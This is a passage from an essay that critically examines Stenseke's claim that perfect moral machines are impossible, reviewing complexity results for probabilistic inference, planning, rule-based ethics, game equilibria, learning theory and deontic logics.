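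Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference, the task of calculating such probabilities precisely, is NP-hard for networks in general, because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let A, B and C be fair coin tosses, and add a variable that is true exactly when both "A or B" and "not A, or C" hold. Four of the eight possible results satisfy both conditions, so the last variable is true with a probability of exactly ½. Calculating this probability therefore makes it possible to count the puzzle's solutions, and the same method works for puzzles with thousands of variables. In *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, Chavez and Cooper (1990) therefore class the task as hard for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one. They report that Cooper's result turned researchers towards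 approximate methods, rules of thumb and the study of average cases, although approximation is also NP-hard in general.

### Plans that respond to news

So far the agent has chosen a fixed plan, but a sensible plan usually has branches, such as "hand out nets, and spray next month if the clinics report more cases". The health agency from the previous section had to find a plan like this with no end date, and no algorithm can solve that problem in general. If the agency plans for only a year, an algorithm exists but may take far too long.

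Suppose first that the agency can see the true level of infection and resistance, which has ten possible states. It works backwards from December, finding the best of its three actions for each state. It then does the same for November, using the December results, and so on back to January. Each month takes about 300 multiplications, so the year takes about 3,600. The agency can ignore what happened in earlier months because the current state contains everything relevant.

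Now suppose the agency sees only a monthly report on whether cases are rising or falling. It no longer knows the state, and every past report is evidence about it. With three actions and two possible reports each month, there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences of actions and reports in a year, and nearly 5 billion billion in two years. An algorithm can explore these sequences one at a time, so it needs little memory.

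Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a limited number of steps is tractable when the agent sees the state, PSPACE-complete when it sees only partial signals, and NP-complete when it receives no signals. Planning with partial signals is harder than planning with none because the plan has to say what to do after each possible signal. They also showed that even if the agency had unlimited time to prepare before January, it probably could not, in general, condense the results into something that a field officer could store and quickly consult.

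The agency could insist on a strategy short enough to write down, which helps a little in theory. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, the problem then drops from PSPACE-complete to a class believed to be somewhat easier. But even calculating the expected score of one short strategy is hard, because a short strategy can still respond differently to an enormous number of histories.

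Even when states are visible, the work of finding the best strategy grows with the number of states, and a world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) studied problems where the input is a very compact description of the world instead of a full list of its states. For some of these problems, finding the best strategy provably takes more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

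Stenseke writes in a footnote that PSPACE-hard problems remain intractable regardless of whether P equals NP, but for PSPACE-complete problems this assumes that P does not equal PSPACE. Nobody has proved this assumption, though few computer scientists expect it to be false.

Another source of difficulty, besides hidden information, is that situations can change while nobody is attending to them. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the unwatched children keep getting into mischief. Social workers with too many families face much the same problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that problems of this kind are PSPACE-hard even if each child's behaviour follows fixed rules with no randomness. Stenseke takes this to mean that no algorithm can ensure the best performance here unless the environment has some structure to exploit.

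### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible rests on results like these, together with others about rules, logic and learning. He makes it conditional on P differing from NP and on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than a standard one. (He writes that the thesis must be false, but his argument needs it to be true. If it were false, some exotic machine might escape his results.)

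The weak point in Stenseke's argument is that it treats his simplified problems as a lower bound on the difficulty of real ones. Extra information can make a problem easier. Finding one name in a shuffled list of a million may take a million look-ups, but it takes about twenty if the list is alphabetical, because the order gives extra information about where the name is.

A general problem is at least as hard as any special case it contains. If rostering nurses is hard, then so is any general planning problem that includes it. But rostering nurses may be easy even if general planning is hard, because the hard inputs could all be planning problems other than rostering.

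Many special cases of the problems above are easy. Suppose the flood coordinator has sixty possible actions, divided among twelve districts with five actions each, and her choices in one district don't affect the others. She can find the best plan for each district separately with 31 questions, or 372 for all twelve. Without that structure, sixty actions would need about a billion billion questions. Or suppose that actions may have negative value on their own, but no two are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, so every adjustment for a pair is zero or positive. Known methods then find the best plan in polynomial time.

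A charity has a hundred projects to choose from, each with a known benefit and price, and wants to do as much good as it can within its budget. Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general. But if the prices are whole numbers of thousands of pounds and the budget is £1 million, the charity can keep a table of the most good it could do with each multiple of £1,000 up to the full budget, and update the table once for each project. That takes about 100,000 steps. The general problem is hard only because it allows prices with hundreds of digits, far more than real projects' prices have.

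Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't a match. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps between such pairs. Finding the swaps that allow the most transplants is NP-hard if no swap may involve more than three pairs, but national programmes routinely find an optimal set of swaps for the patients they have.

Stenseke acknowledges that structure helps. For instance, finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is tractable if the network has a low treewidth or if one explanation is very probable. But he replies that nothing guarantees that such conditions hold in reality, and that a network simplified for speed may misrepresent what causes what. This is a fair warning to engineers, since deleting the arrow from rain to stress to make the arithmetic easier will produce a wrong answer. It is a much weaker defence of the impossibility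 claim, because nothing guarantees that reality is unstructured either, and the burden of proof is on the person who claims that something is impossible.

Not every kind of structure helps. Shimony (1994) proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that finding the most probable values of all the variables in a network stays NP-hard under various restrictions on the network's shape. Structure such as conditional independence often makes inference easier (textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*), but someone has to check whether a particular network has structure that helps.

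People also cope by considering only a few options. The coordinator probably never thinks of more than five or six things to do, and with so few she can compare every plan. She can then decide quickly, but her decision may not be the best one. To be sure that it is, she would need a reason to think that the best plan includes none of the options she ignored. She may have one, since most things she could do in a flood, such as reorganising the library, are obviously useless.

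### What would show that real cases are hard

A moral problem can easily be constructed that is as hard as any in NP. For example, a kidnapper might promise to release his hostages if and only if he is sent a solution to an enormous 3-SAT puzzle. The best act is to send a solution, if there is one, and finding it means solving the puzzle. So if P differs from NP, no machine can find the best act quickly in every possible situation, and none can be perfect by that standard. This shows little about ethics in particular, because the same argument would rule out a perfect plumber if a repair could depend on solving such a puzzle.

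Some real cases have the same form. Criminals have locked hospitals' records using RSA, a widely used encryption system. A typical RSA public key contains a number 617 digits long, and anyone who finds its two prime factors can work out the private key and unlock the records without paying. A hospital that has the public key has all the information it needs and lacks only computing time. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, but cryptographers believe that existing computers cannot practically factor numbers this large. If they are right, no existing machine can always do the best thing, because doing so would sometimes require factoring such a number. Stenseke's conclusion is therefore probably true of real machines in the real world. But it rests on a few unusual cases, from which we can infer little about how often a machine would fall short in ordinary ones.

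To show that ordinary cases are hard, a proof would have to start from such cases. One way would be to prove that every 3-SAT puzzle can be translated quickly into a recognisable kind of moral problem, such as dividing carers' time between elderly people. The translation would have to produce believable cases, with realistic needs and numbers of a sensible size. That would be much stronger evidence than a proof about arbitrary value functions, although it would still concern the worst cases.

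The other way is to measure real cases. Researchers could collect decisions from hospitals, charities and emergency services, record each one in all its morally relevant detail, and time the best exact programs as the cases get bigger. They could also measure the treewidth of the networks that describe those cases. If it stays at around five however many people a decision affects, exact inference takes little computation. If it grows in proportion to the number of people, the methods described here will fail beyond a few dozen people, and exact answers would require a new algorithm that exploits some other regularity.

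## Whether rules or training make moral reasoning cheaper

Someone who follows a rule against lying doesn't have to work out the consequences of each lie. Many people in machine ethics therefore see duty-based ethics as an alternative to consequentialism that needs less computation, and Stenseke cites a survey in which 22 of 50 implemented systems use some element of it. He also cites a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which doing a second mental task at the same time slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements.

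Stenseke thinks that rules often fail to make moral reasoning easier to compute. Rules let an agent judge a finished plan with little computation, provided that someone has already decided which actions are wrong. They help much less when the agent has to come up with a plan, or when someone has to work out what the rules should be.

### Judging a finished plan

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), an earlier version of their 2020 analysis, examines how hard it is for a program to judge an existing plan. The plan is a list of actions whose effects the program knows exactly. Each action and each fact has a number, which is negative if it is bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. An outcome's value is the sum of the numbers for all the facts that hold at the end.

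| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | Time proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | every harm at the end would still be there whichever of its actions the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do no harm as a means | no harm at the end helps to bring about the agent's goal | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | every harm at the end would still be there whatever the agent did | PSPACE-complete |
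| Utilitarianism | no available plan leads to a better outcome | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test checks each action once, but the harm tests may take far longer. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Here, "no" means that the plan does harm, and a program can prove it by naming some of the plan's actions and showing that the harm disappears without them. To show that a plan does no harm, a program may have to rule out every selection of actions, and a plan with forty actions has about a trillion. Testing the actions one at a time can miss harm. Suppose a robot opens two valves, and either one alone would flood a hospital ward. The ward still floods if the robot opens only one valve, so a program that tested each action separately would conclude that neither did any harm.

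Lindner and colleagues prove that this test is hard by building a plan around a 3-SAT puzzle. The plan contains one action for each variable. Keeping the action makes the variable true, and leaving it out makes it false. Later actions check the puzzle's conditions, and the agent can avoid the harm only if all of them hold, so the harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Checking whether the principle of double effect is satisfied is co-NP-complete too. The principle allows harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, but not as a means. It has five conditions, and a program can check all of them quickly except the ban on harm as a means.

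Utilitarianism requires more computation because it compares the plan with everything else the agent could have done, not only with shortened versions of the same plan. The proof takes any planning task, such as getting a robot through a warehouse, and adds two facts, each with a utility of 1. The robot can bring about the first immediately, but the second only after finishing the task. A plan that brings about only the first fact is permissible exactly if the task is impossible. A program that could judge this plan could therefore tell whether the task has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

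Asimov's First Law is about as rule-like as a moral principle can be, yet it is in the same class as utilitarianism. The reason is its second half, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. To obey it, the robot has to know whether any other plan would have prevented the harm. (The formal version is also impossible to satisfy in the usual trolley case. Somebody dies whether or not the agent pulls the lever, and each death was avoidable.)

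The amount of computation a principle requires depends on how many alternatives it makes relevant, and rules differ greatly in this respect. This makes it less surprising that Reynolds put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, since a duty that refers to what would otherwise have happened can easily require as much computation as maximizing the good.

As with Lanzarone and Gobbo's logic programs, even the test that takes little computation works only because a person has already made the moral judgements. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) builds on this test with the example of a robot that looks after an elderly man called Frank. The robot can get him to exercise either by begging him or by falsely telling him that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy. The program can classify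 the lie as wrong because somebody has already labelled that action as a lie and as bad. A real robot would first have to recognise that its statement was a lie, which depends on what its owners intend to do.

Stenseke makes a similar point about the rule "do not harm others". For a self-driving car, it translates fairly well into avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in more ways than anyone can list in advance. People find such rules easy partly because they share much background knowledge, and partly because courts and lawyers deal with the difficult cases.

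### Coming up with a plan

Even with a quick deontological test for plans, an agent still has to find a plan to test. If none of the available actions is bad in itself, every plan passes, so finding a permissible plan that reaches the goal is the same PSPACE-complete problem as finding any plan that reaches it.

Prohibitions avoid this difficulty because an agent can obey them by doing nothing, so the empty plan always passes the do-no-harm test. But a lifeguard with a duty to rescue swimmers must find a way to reach them. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) evaluates several ways to generate plans that achieve something without doing harm.

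Rules can still save a planner a lot of work, because it can stop at the first acceptable plan. If one plan in a thousand is acceptable, a planner that tries plans at random will find one after about a thousand attempts on average, whether there are a million plans or a billion billion. A utilitarian who insists on the best plan may have to keep searching. But a consequentialist who accepts any sufficiently good outcome saves just as much work as the rule-follower, so the saving comes from lower standards and has little to do with whether the agent follows duties or weighs consequences.

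### Saving the answer for next time

Stenseke and Balkenius tested how many steps an agent can save by turning its own conclusions into rules. They simulated a world with ten situations, each offering several actions. Every action had a fixed value, a random whole number from −40 to +40, which the agent didn't know until it tried the action. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted the steps.

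ConsExplore tried every action in a situation, then searched the recorded values for the best one each time the situation came up again. ConsExploit repeated any action that had a positive value. It was much faster, but its results were only satisfactory. ConsExploreDeo worked like ConsExplore until it found the best action, then saved it as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". It reached the same optimal results as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the resources.

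This is a fair demonstration that rules can save time, but it doesn't show that deontology needs less computation than consequentialism. ConsExplore repeats a calculation whose answer can't have changed. ConsExploreDeo is also a consequentialist agent, but it stores the answer, and Stenseke and Balkenius describe it as a form of rule consequentialism. The time saved also depends on how often situations recur. Each situation came up thirty times on average, and if every situation had been new, the rules would have saved no time.

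Finding the rules also required trying untested actions, each with an almost even chance of doing harm, because 40 of the 81 possible values are negative. That doesn't matter in a simulation, but a hospital couldn't let a machine learn this way.

If deliberating takes *d* steps, looking up a rule takes *r* and preparing the rule takes *c*, the rule saves as many steps as it took to prepare after *c*/(*d* − *r*) uses. A rule that takes a month of computing to prepare and saves an hour per decision makes up for that month after about 720 decisions.

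In the extreme case, an agent could store an answer for every possible situation and never deliberate. Stenseke points out that this saves time but uses more memory. If fifty yes-or-no facts can matter, there are 2⁵⁰ situations, so the agent needs more than a million billion entries. A rule book is short only if each rule covers many situations, and then somebody has to make sure that each rule is right in every situation it covers.

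Even unlimited preparation probably can't avoid this problem in general. Suppose that for every size of 3-SAT puzzle, there were a rule book of polynomial length with which a machine could solve all puzzles of that size in polynomial time. The computer scientists Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that seem to get progressively harder, would then collapse to its second level. Most computer scientists do not expect such a collapse. If they are right, a rule book for an NP-hard moral problem must be enormous, slow to use or sometimes wrong.

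### Rules that everyone could accept

A machine that takes its rules from the law or a religious text doesn't have to justify them. But many philosophers think a rule is binding only if the people it affects could accept it, and checking this takes computation.

Stenseke begins with the golden rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". In its simplest form, the agent asks whether it would accept each action if somebody else did it. With *n* actions and *p* preferences, this takes *n* × *p* checks. The rule can also easily give the wrong answer. As Kant noted, a judge who wouldn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there.

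A better version consults the preferences of everyone else, which takes *n* × *p* × *o* checks for *n* actions, *p* preferences per person and *o* other people. With two actions, five preferences each and 8 billion people, that is 80 billion checks. A machine that does a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, so getting 80 billion facts about what people want is a greater obstacle than computing time.

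These counts leave out what to do when people's preferences conflict. If the agent may act only when nobody objects, it can hardly do anything. If it picks the action that satisfies the highest total of preferences, it becomes a consequentialist. The counts also treat *n* as the number of separate actions. If the agent can combine actions freely, it has 2ⁿ − 1 options instead of *n*, as in the flood example.

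Stenseke also considers a version that applies the golden rule to your general behaviour, in the way you would want others to apply it to theirs. This avoids the problem of the judge, who presumably wants other judges to be fair and not merely lenient. But Stenseke doubts that anyone can say how much computation this version takes without a computational description of an adult human.

Under Kant's own test, the categorical imperative, you should act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that you could will everyone to follow. One of his examples is borrowing money with a false promise to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money this way.

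In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways a computer might run this test. It could check whether the universal version of the maxim contradicts itself, add common-sense knowledge to that check, or check whether the maxim fits with those it has already accepted. The first check is too weak, because "everyone makes false promises" contradicts nothing until the machine has information about how lenders will react. With that information, the machine is again predicting consequences, now those of a whole society adopting the maxim.

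The machine also has to choose which maxim to test. If each of twenty circumstances of an act could be included in the maxim or left out, there are about a million possible maxims. A sufficiently detailed one, such as "people with my name may lie on my birthday", will pass the test however bad the act is.

### Rules that people have a reason to keep

Other philosophers look for rules that self-interested people would agree to and keep. Suppose two fishermen share a lake. If both use wide-meshed nets, which spare the young fish, each earns 4. If both use fine-meshed nets, each earns 2. If they use different nets, the one with the fine mesh earns 3 and the other earns 0. Once both use wide nets, neither can gain by switching alone, so the rule "use wide nets" needs no enforcement. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. But both using fine nets is also an equilibrium, since a fisherman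 who switched alone would earn 0 instead of 2.

The better equilibrium is easy to find here because there are only four combinations to check, but with thirty fishermen there would be about a billion. Stenseke reports that finding even one equilibrium is thought to be intractable in general, although one always exists if the players may choose at random. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium gives the players at least a certain joint payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that even approximating the best joint payoff is hard.

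An equilibrium is easier to compute if the players can all respond to a shared signal. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and neither would gain by ignoring it. This is called a correlated equilibrium, and a machine can find one in polynomial time. It can also find the best one if it has a table of everyone's payoffs for every combination of choices, but for thirty fishermen with two choices each, that table has about a billion rows. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found in 2008 that when the game is described compactly instead, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for nearly every class of game they studied.

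Stenseke concludes that agents who must justify their rules in this way face intractable problems. He applies this to theories based on self-interest and also to Kantian ethics, but the application to Kantian ethics seems mistaken. Suppose a fisherman could earn 5 instead of 3 by secretly using a fine net while the other used a wide one. Both using wide nets would still give the highest joint payoff, but it would no longer be an equilibrium, because each fisherman could gain by cheating. People need a moral rule in cases like this. Kant asked what everyone could will, not what would benefit each person, so the theorems about equilibria don't apply to his test. They do apply to contractarianism, which derives morality from self-interest, and they matter to anyone designing laws that people will keep without much enforcement.

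Agents also don't each have to find the rules for themselves. Stenseke imagines two populations with the same cooperative habits. In one, self-interested people arrived at these habits over thousands of interactions. In the other, mothers told their children always to be kind. Both populations are equally well off, although only the first has any idea why the habits work. Inheriting rules takes little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. For example, a village in which everyone has always used fine nets also has a stable custom, but it earns half of what it could.

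### Training as advance payment

A machine can also learn to make moral judgements from examples. Stenseke distinguishes between the time needed to train such a system, the number of examples it needs (its sample complexity), and the time it takes to answer once trained. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard way of analysing learning from examples, called "probably approximately correct" learning.

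Suppose a learner has a list of *H* candidate rules, one of which gives the right verdict in every case. It sees *m* random cases with their correct verdicts and picks any candidate that fits them all. A candidate that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*m*). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most *H* × exp(−ε*m*). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

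*m* = (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ).

If each case is described by fifty yes-or-no facts, and each candidate has the form "the act is permissible if these facts hold and those do not", there are 3⁵⁰ candidates, because each fact can be required, excluded or ignored. About 6,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. If the right verdicts could follow any pattern, the formula would give about 78 million billion examples, far more than there are possible cases. Learning therefore takes few examples only if morality has a pattern that the learner's candidates can express.

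Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the rule quickly. Suppose an act is permissible if it meets either of two such lists of conditions. About 11,400 examples are then enough, less than twice as many as before. But Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard. (It becomes easy if the learner may write its rule in a different form, so the choice of representation can matter more than the amount of data.)

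The accuracy guarantee also holds only for cases from the same source as the training examples. If one case in 200 is an emergency, a learner could get every emergency wrong and still be 99% accurate. It also learns the verdicts people gave it, right or wrong.

Language models involve the same exchange on a far larger scale. Developers use enormous computing power to train a model, which can then give a moral verdict in seconds. This training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers people would rank highly. Karp and Lipton's theorem applies here too, because a trained model is in effect a rule book of fixed length. However long the training, a model of manageable size probably can't answer every case of an NP-hard problem both quickly and correctly. Models that reason at length before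 answering move some of the computation back to the moment of decision.

A model that quickly judges whether the robot may lie to Frank has learned something that covers the case, but it may not have compared the available plans, and comparing them could still be hard. Correct verdicts on a wide range of unfamiliar cases would be good evidence that ordinary moral problems contain regularities that make them easier than the worst-case theorems suggest. But it is difficult to establish which verdicts are correct. Agreement with people shows that a model can predict human opinion, and people tend to answer quickly too. A better test would use problems such as kidney exchange, where researchers can find the best answer with an exact program and measure how far the model falls short.

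Another test works even when nobody knows the correct answers, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave models and people the same dilemmas. Unlike the people, most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to do it. By comparing models with and without the later training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers traced the bias mainly to that training. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but anyone can repeat the test by asking each question both ways.

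## The cost of reasoning in deontic logic

A machine that follows many rules has to work out what they jointly require. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, provides exact methods for this. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject in 1951, and it is now a popular tool in machine ethics. Stenseke reviews how much computation deontic logics need and concludes that using them generally makes moral reasoning intractable. The theorems he relies on are correct, but most of them concern a task that a machine acting on moral rules seldom has to perform.

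### Duty as truth in every acceptable world

Standard deontic logic adds an operator for "it ought to be that" to propositional logic, which combines statements using "not", "and", "or" and "if". Logicians interpret this operator using a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, some of which count as morally acceptable. For example, a patient ought to be fed if he is fed in every acceptable world. Feeding him is permitted if he is fed in at least one of them, and forbidden if he is fed in none. The logic also requires at least one acceptable world, so duties can never contradict each other.

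In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic can produce a contradiction when somebody fails in a duty. Suppose you ought to help your neighbour, and it ought to be that if you help him, you tell him you are coming. If you don't help him, you ought not to tell him you are coming. You don't help him. These four statements seem compatible. But you help him in every acceptable world, so you also tell him in every acceptable world, and therefore you ought to tell him. Since you don't help him, you also ought not to tell him. Both duties can hold only if there are no acceptable worlds, and the logic requires at least one.

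The usual measure of a logic's complexity is how hard it is to test whether a formula could be true in some possible situation. The same test can show whether a formula is valid, meaning true in every possible situation, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation could not be true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the test is NP-complete for propositional logic. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that it is PSPACE-complete for several basic logics in the modal family, which includes standard deontic logic.

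The extra computation comes from nesting, as in "Patients ought to be permitted to refuse treatment", which puts a permission inside an obligation. To test this formula, a program has to describe the acceptable worlds and then, for each of them, the worlds that would be acceptable from there. Each further layer can double the number of worlds, so a formula with thirty layers may need about a billion. But it is hard to think of a moral rule with more than two or three layers, and Joseph Halpern proved in 1995 that when the number of layers is fixed, the test for basic modal logic is only NP-complete.

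### Adding action, time, agents and quantifiers

Standard deontic logic can express that a patient ought to be fed, but not which act would feed him. Propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists invented to verify programs, has an operator for each action, meaning "after this action, the following is certain to hold". John-Jules Meyer used it in 1988 to define a forbidden action as one that leads to a violation. The logic can combine actions into sequences, choices and loops, so a rule can forbid giving a second tablet after the first without forbidding either tablet on its own.

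Testing formulas in this logic is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. A short formula can describe a process that counts through all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* facts before it reaches a violation, and a program may have to follow the whole count. Expressing deadlines and promises requires operators for time, such as "always" and "until". Testing formulas in linear temporal logic, the standard logic with these operators, is PSPACE-complete.

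Reasoning about responsibility requires a way to express who brought something about. "Seeing to it that" logic, or STIT, models a situation as a set of agents who each choose one option. Anna sees to it that the patient is safe if her choice guarantees his safety whatever the others choose. This distinguishes making sure of something from not preventing it. Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard found in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) that testing whether a STIT formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for one agent. For several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a machine can check in exponential time.

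Reasoning about groups is harder. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling studied a small language for describing what groups could have ensured. It can express, for example, that two doctors could not have stopped a patient's pain without making him drowsy, which matters to anyone who excuses unavoidable side effects. That sentence contains two kinds of negation, one in "could not" and one in "without". If the language allows only one of the two kinds, reasoning in it is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. If it allows both and there are more than three agents, reasoning in it is undecidable.

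Stenseke cites this as a result about a fragment used to build deontic STIT. But the language has no operator for obligation, so the undecidability comes from describing groups, not from moral concepts. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) covers logics of individual agents' duties, and these logics are decidable.

The last addition is quantifiers, words such as "everyone" and "someone". They distinguish "it ought to be that somebody saves the drowning man", which each bystander may leave to the others, from "there is somebody who ought to save him", which may be true because one of them is a lifeguard. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that first-order logic, which adds quantifiers to propositional logic, is undecidable even without duties. Validity is still semi-decidable, because every valid formula has a proof, and a program that lists all possible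 proofs will eventually find that proof.

A program with a known list of people can avoid this problem by writing out every instance. With 30 patients and 10 nurses, "every patient has a nurse" becomes a formula built from 300 simple statements, each that a particular nurse looks after a particular patient. Such formulas can take up a lot of space. A rule against telling one person about another person's illness involves three people (the teller, the listener and the patient), so it has about a million instances in a community of a hundred.

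### Norms as instructions

Rules can also be interpreted without possible worlds. In 1937 the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that commands are neither true nor false, which makes it puzzling how one command could follow logically from others. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, avoids this puzzle by treating a norm as an instruction. Each norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), read as "given *a*, *x* is obligatory", and a set of norms takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

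Sun and Robaldo showed in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* that deciding whether given facts create a given duty is coNP-complete in most versions of input/output logic, but they left one of the four main versions open. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023) showed in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* that this version is coNP-complete too. They also showed how to turn each such question into a single propositional formula of polynomial size, so that existing programs for propositional logic can answer it.

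Sun and Robaldo's proof that it is hard to decide whether a statement is obligatory uses an empty rule book. With no norms, only logical truths are obligatory, so the problem becomes deciding whether a statement is a logical truth, which is already coNP-complete. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from complicated propositional formulas, and reasoning may be easier with a rule book whose conditions are simple lists of facts.

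To handle cases like Chisholm's, the machine looks for the largest sets of norms that are compatible with the facts and with each other. You have already failed to help your neighbour, so it sets that duty aside and keeps the other two norms, which yield only the duty not to tell him you are coming. Sometimes there are several largest sets. Suppose that if Alice is invited to dinner, Bob must be too, that if Bob is invited, Carol must be too, and that if Carol is invited, Alice must not be. Alice has already been invited. Any two of these norms are compatible with that fact, but all three are not, so each pair is a largest set. The machine then needs a policy for deciding which duties to accept, and computation cannot show which policy is better. A "credulous" machine accepts every duty that follows from at least one largest set, so it invites Bob and Carol. A "sceptical" machine accepts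 only duties that follow from all of them, so it invites nobody else.

With this way of handling conflicts, the problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even a machine that could instantly answer any question in NP may then have to search through exponentially many sets of norms. The proof uses a very unusual rule book, which unconditionally demands both *p* and not-*p*, both *q* and not-*q*, and so on. Thirty such pairs can be resolved in about a billion ways. Real rule books contain conflicts too, but if one contained thirty direct contradictions, rewriting it would help more than using a faster computer.

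Sun and Robaldo also found that how hard it is to check whether something is permitted depends on what "permitted" means. Suppose a legal code says only that people with salaries must pay tax and that people over 18 may vote. In one sense, the code doesn't permit someone with a salary to vote, because having a salary doesn't imply being over 18. Checking this kind of permission is coNP-complete in most versions. In another sense, the code does permit it, because a new law against voting by people with salaries would conflict with the rights of salaried adults. Checking this second kind is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, since a program may have to search through possible cases to find a conflict. The second check is useful to a legislator but unnecessary for a robot at a door.

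### A logic that runs in linear time

Defeasible logic consists of rules whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them, and a ranking that determines which rule wins when two conflict. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, proved that a program can draw all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, added obligations and permissions and kept the running time linear.

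Their logic can express bans and explicit exceptions to them, called strong permissions. For example, one rule forbids private cars at weekends when the air is badly polluted, and another permits them in an emergency. A weak permission is just the absence of a ban. The logic can also express duties that apply when someone breaks an earlier one. A contract may require a customer to pay within seven days, or failing that to pay 5% interest, or failing that 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has still complied with the contract, though less well than one who paid on time.

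The program is fast because it strictly limits what rules can contain. Each condition or conclusion must be a single fact or duty, or its negation. Users cannot write a rule about what ought to be permitted, or tell the program that one of two things is true without saying which.

The table compares the computational complexity of reasoning in the logics discussed so far. In the last three rows, the task is to work out whether given facts create a given duty. In the other rows, it is to test whether a formula could be true.

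| Logic | Can express | Cannot express | Cost | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Facts and their combinations | The difference between what happens and what ought to happen | NP-complete | Cook, 1971 |
| Standard deontic logic | Duty, permission and prohibition | Who must act; conflicting duties | PSPACE-complete | Ladner, 1977 |
| Propositional dynamic logic | What a series of actions leads to | Who could have prevented it | EXPTIME-complete | Fischer and Ladner, 1979; Pratt, 1980 |
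| STIT with individual agents | Who made sure of something | What people can ensure together | NEXPTIME-complete | Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard |
| STIT with groups | What a group could or could not have ensured | Duties, unless someone adds them | Undecidable with more than three agents | Schwarzentruber and Semmling |
| First-order logic | "Everyone" and "someone" | Duties, unless someone adds them | Undecidable, but validity is semi-decidable | Church and Turing, 1936 |
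| Input/output logic, conflicts ignored | Conditional duties | What to do when duties clash | coNP-complete | Sun and Robaldo; Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas |
| Input/output logic, conflicts handled | Clashing duties and duties after a violation | Who must act | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Sun and Robaldo |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Exceptions, priorities, penalties and two kinds of permission | Either-or facts; duties about duties | Linear time | Governatori and colleagues |

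### Three different tasks

In deontic logic, judging one case is easier than judging all cases. Similarly, an accountant can check a tax return in an hour without being able to say whether two tax codes would agree on every possible return.

Testing validity means checking whether a formula holds in every possible situation. People who write rules need this test to find out, for example, whether two rules could ever conflict or whether a new rule adds anything to the existing ones. They can usually spend weeks on it, and they can accept an occasional inconclusive result.

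Checking a situation means determining whether one fully described case complies with a rule. In basic modal logic, this takes time proportional to the size of the description multiplied by the length of the rule, whereas testing validity is PSPACE-complete. A program marks where the smallest parts of the rule hold, then uses these marks to work out the larger parts. Checking is manageable even in group STIT when there are few agents. Ten agents with four options each have 1,048,576 combinations of choices, and a program can go through them all to see what any group could have ensured. Thirty agents would have far too many combinations to go through, but the problem would still be decidable.

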